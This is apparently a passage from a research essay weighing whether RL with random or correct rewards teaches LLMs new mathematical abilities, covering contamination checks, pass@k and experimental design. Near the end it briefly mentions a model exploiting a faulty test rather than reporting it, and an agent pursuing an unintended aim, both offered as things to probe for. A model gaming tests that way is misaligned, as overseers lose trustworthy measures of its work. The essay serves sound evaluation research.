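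The phrase "already there" is also ambiguous. The answer to a mathematics problem follows entirely from the question, which Mao and colleagues write as

H(Y | X) = 0

where H is the uncertainty about the answer Y that remains once the question X is known. For example, the number 8,633 determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, but most people would need some time to find them. Training can't add information about the factors that the number lacks. It can make the factors easier to find.

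Mao and colleagues use predictive V-information, which measures how much information a limited class of predictors can extract from a representation. Computation can increase this quantity even when the total information stored stays the same. On this view, whether a model "has" an ability depends on how much further training we allow, so they define reachability relative to a stated procedure and budget.

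A large gain from random rewards is good evidence that a model was close to having an ability, since random updates don't seem to create one from nothing. An OLMo 2 checkpoint from early in pretraining, after 34 billion tokens, reached only 2.0% on arithmetic in the best of eight random-reward runs. But Mao and colleagues do not claim that a complete method for solving the problems existed before training. They also accept that the improvement could be superficial, with the model only producing correct responses more reliably. Asking the same question in several equivalent forms would help to distinguish a general method from a superficial improvement, because a model with such a method should give the same answer each time.

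### A flat result as evidence of clean data

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used random rewards in *Olmo 3* to check for contamination, meaning that evaluation questions had leaked into the base model's earlier training. They trained the model with these rewards on a public set of questions they had built for studying reinforcement learning. They reasoned that if the model had memorised evaluation answers, this training should bring them out and raise its scores.

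Every benchmark score either fell or stayed flat, apart from random fluctuations. Ettinger and colleagues take this as evidence that they had removed the overlap.

A random-reward test can reliably detect memorisation only if random rewards reliably bring out memorised answers, and they did not with Qwen2.5-7B. Wu and colleagues found that this model could complete about a fifth of the MATH-500 questions from memory. Yet when Shao and colleagues tested it, the random reward was the only one that did not clearly improve it, so the test would have wrongly classed the model as clean.

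Random rewards can also produce gains where the model almost certainly has nothing to recall. Mao and colleagues later found this with a late mid-training checkpoint of OLMo 3 7B on newly generated arithmetic, where four of eight runs gained more than ten points and the other four ended below the starting score. If results in the earlier check had varied as much, a single run would have missed the gain half the time.

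The two results don't contradict each other, because the experiments were very different. The later study tested a checkpoint from before the model's final stage of training on long documents, and allowed it at most 96 tokens to answer simple word problems. Ettinger and colleagues used AIME math problems and allowed 32,000 tokens.

The differences also suggest other reasons for the flat result. Ettinger and colleagues chose plain prompts that suited the base model, which left fewer formatting problems for random updates to fix. They also removed every training question that the model solved in all eight attempts. The remaining questions were harder, and Chen and colleagues found that random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B less on hard questions. Clay and colleagues instead attribute the flat result to OLMo 3 lacking the strong mathematical tendencies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

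A flat result may prove little about whether a model is contaminated. Suppose random rewards improve 60% of contaminated models and 20% of clean ones, and a given model is equally likely to be either. If its score stays flat, the chance that it is contaminated falls from 50% to 33%. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Researchers could measure how reliably random rewards reveal contamination by training a copy of OLMo 3 on the test questions, then giving it random rewards. If the copy's score jumped in nearly every run, a flat score for the original model would be much stronger evidence that it hadn't trained on those questions. OLMo 3's training data is public, so anyone can also search it for the questions directly, which gives better evidence than either outcome of a random-reward run.

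The random-reward experiment is more convincing as a control for the correct-reward runs. With correct rewards, the same base model improved greatly on AIME within a few hundred steps. Random rewards brought no such improvement, so the gain from correct rewards probably didn't come from extra updates, a better answer format or anything else that both kinds of training provide.

### Why equal gains can have different causes

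Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones. This would mean that at least 74% of the gain from correct rewards came from abilities the model already had, if random rewards can't teach mathematics and both kinds of training improve the model in the same way.

Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right. On another 20 it finds the right answer but doesn't state it clearly, and on the last 30 its mathematics is wrong. After training with random rewards, it states its answer clearly on 18 of the 20. After training with correct rewards instead, it states its answer clearly on 10 of the 20 and corrects its mathematics on 8 of the 30. Its score rises from 50% to 68% in both cases, but only the correct rewards improve its mathematics.

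A better prompt would expose the difference between random and correct rewards. If the prompt made the untrained model state every answer it found, the model would score 70% before training. Random rewards would then add nothing, while correct rewards could still add eight points.

After training with correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code less often than it had before training, while after training with random rewards it used code far more often. The two runs changed the model in different ways, even though much of the score gain was similar.

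### What repeated sampling shows

Separate evidence from Yue and colleagues (2025) suggests that correct rewards mostly bring out existing abilities. They compared trained and untrained models by pass@k and found that the trained models do better on a single attempt, but the untrained models catch up and eventually overtake them as the number of attempts grows. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, by Wen, Liu and colleagues, summarises and partly reproduces these results.

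For example, an untrained model might solve one question on 30% of attempts and another on 2%. After training, it could solve the first on 90% of attempts and never solve the second.

| Attempts per question (k) | Pass@k before training | Pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Training nearly tripled ordinary accuracy, but the model could no longer solve one of the questions. Yue and colleagues proposed that this generally happens. In their view, the untrained model already contains every correct line of reasoning, and training only makes some of them more frequent and others less frequent. If so, correct and random rewards would differ mainly in how well they select among existing behaviours.

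Wen and colleagues reply that untrained models get many of these extra answers by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. A model can likewise reach the right number by accident through wrong reasoning.

They therefore count an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek judged each solution several times. The test compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version that another team had trained with correct rewards on about 17,000 problems. By ordinary pass@k, the untrained model caught up with the trained one, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, even at 1,024 attempts. The gap was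 largest on AIME 2025, which came out after the base model's training data ended.

The result depends on a fairly small model's ability to judge difficult mathematics. Reinforcement learning may also have made the solutions easier to follow, which could affect the model's judgments even if the logic was no better. Wen and colleagues reduced this risk by checking by hand some cases where the answer was marked correct but the reasoning was not. The advantage was also smaller on MATH-500 and AMC, and it disappeared on Minerva Math, which contains many physics problems.

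Programming problems are a useful check because a model can't solve them by guessing a final number. On most versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, AceReason-Nemotron-7B beat the model it was trained from on ordinary pass@k, even with many attempts. A second trained model, Skywork-OR1, did the same on the newest version, and its gains came only from medium and hard problems. These results are strong evidence against the claim that training never extends what a model can solve within a realistic number of attempts.

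Higher pass@k scores after training are limited evidence that correct rewards create abilities from nothing. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has only about a 10% chance of solving it within 1,024. Even a pass@1,024 test would probably miss that ability before training, so if training then made the solution common, the ability would look new. In practice, though, a model that solves a problem so rarely can hardly be said to have the ability.

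### Tasks that only correct rewards improved

If correct rewards did nothing that random ones couldn't, there should be few tasks where only the correct ones work. Mao and colleagues found several. Each row below compares eight random-reward runs with two correct-reward runs, or four for Python:

| Model and task | Before training | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B after its first training stage, arithmetic | 15.5% | 90.5–93.5% | 0–15.0% |
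| SmolLM2-1.7B at its last tested checkpoint, arithmetic | 3.0% | 54.0–78.0% | 2.0–7.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B after 462 billion tokens, facts about invented people | 3.0% | 97.0–97.5% | 1.0–26.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B about halfway through mid-training, Python | 0% | 22.0–23.5% | 0–1.0% |

The model had to choose among four cities in the third row, so its score of 26% is about what guessing would give. Correct rewards produced steady gains on the long calculations in RandomCalculation, but random rewards did not.

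These results show that information about correct answers mattered, but not that it taught the model a whole new skill. In the third row, the trainer gave the model 2,000 rewards of 1 or 0, carrying at most 2,000 bits (250 bytes) of information, about as much as two or three sentences of text. It seems more likely that this feedback strengthened some of the model's existing tendencies than that it taught it from scratch how to combine facts. Drawing out an existing ability can therefore require correct rewards too, and a model that gains nothing from random rewards may still have had most of the ability before training.

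Clay and colleagues use more detailed rewards to make a stronger case that rewards can teach a model new behaviour. They first fine-tuned models so that a desired behaviour almost disappeared. In one task, a single problem from AIME 2025, a language model then gave partial credit for any of five parts of the solution. They conclude that a sufficiently detailed and correct reward can teach a model to do something it almost never did before.

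That conclusion is plausible, because each partial success gives training something to strengthen. However, rewarding the parts of one known solution comes close to showing the model that solution, and fine-tuning may have hidden the original behaviour without erasing it. The experiment shows what reinforcement learning can do under favourable conditions, but most mathematics training still gives each answer a single right-or-wrong reward.

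### Behaviour outside the test

A higher test score is also weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere. When Mao and colleagues trained two OLMo 2 checkpoints on shared rollouts, the later one became more accurate on average, but the share of its responses with a marked final answer fell from 93.5% to about half, a drop that the main score did not reflect.

The score also does not show what a model is trying to achieve, if anything. For example, the CoinRun agent's training score did not show that it had learned to run to the right. A model that solves more equations after random-reward training could have any number of aims, because the random rewards did not favour any of them and the test included no situation in which they would lead to different answers. To find out, researchers would need to test the model in situations where different aims lead to different behaviour, such as programming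 tasks with a faulty test that the model can either report or exploit.

### What an informative test needs

A random-reward run is most useful as one of several comparisons, with the same questions, algorithm and number of updates in each. A good experiment would include:

- **Several model families.** Qwen2.5-Math-7B responds so readily to almost any reward that a gain on it alone is little evidence for a new method.
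- **Problems newer than the model.** They should match the older benchmark in style and difficulty, so that a smaller gain points to recall. There should also be several hundred of them. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is about nine points on 30 problems and two points on 500.
- **A well-prompted baseline.** Researchers should try several prompts on the untrained model and choose the best on separate questions. Otherwise, training gets credit for repairing a bad prompt.
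- **A format-only control.** If a reward for readable answers produces the same gain as a new method, the method may have taught the model only to finish and present its solutions.
- **Many seeds, reported as means.** If none of eight runs improves much, the true success rate could still be as high as 37%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 32 failures, the limit falls to 11%. The individual scores matter too, because a mean can hide a few large gains among many losses.
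- **Pass@k before and after training.** This shows whether the model solves new problems or only solves the same ones more often. On problems with easily guessed answers, the reasoning needs checking as well. Mao and colleagues leave the effect of random rewards on pass@k to future research.

The main obstacle is computing time. Testing three model families with four kinds of reward and eight seeds takes 96 runs. Shao and colleagues needed 24 hours per run, so 96 runs would take more than three months on a machine with eight A100 processors. Mao and colleagues managed 932 runs by training only small adapters on short answers, which made many seeds practical but limited them to much easier problems.
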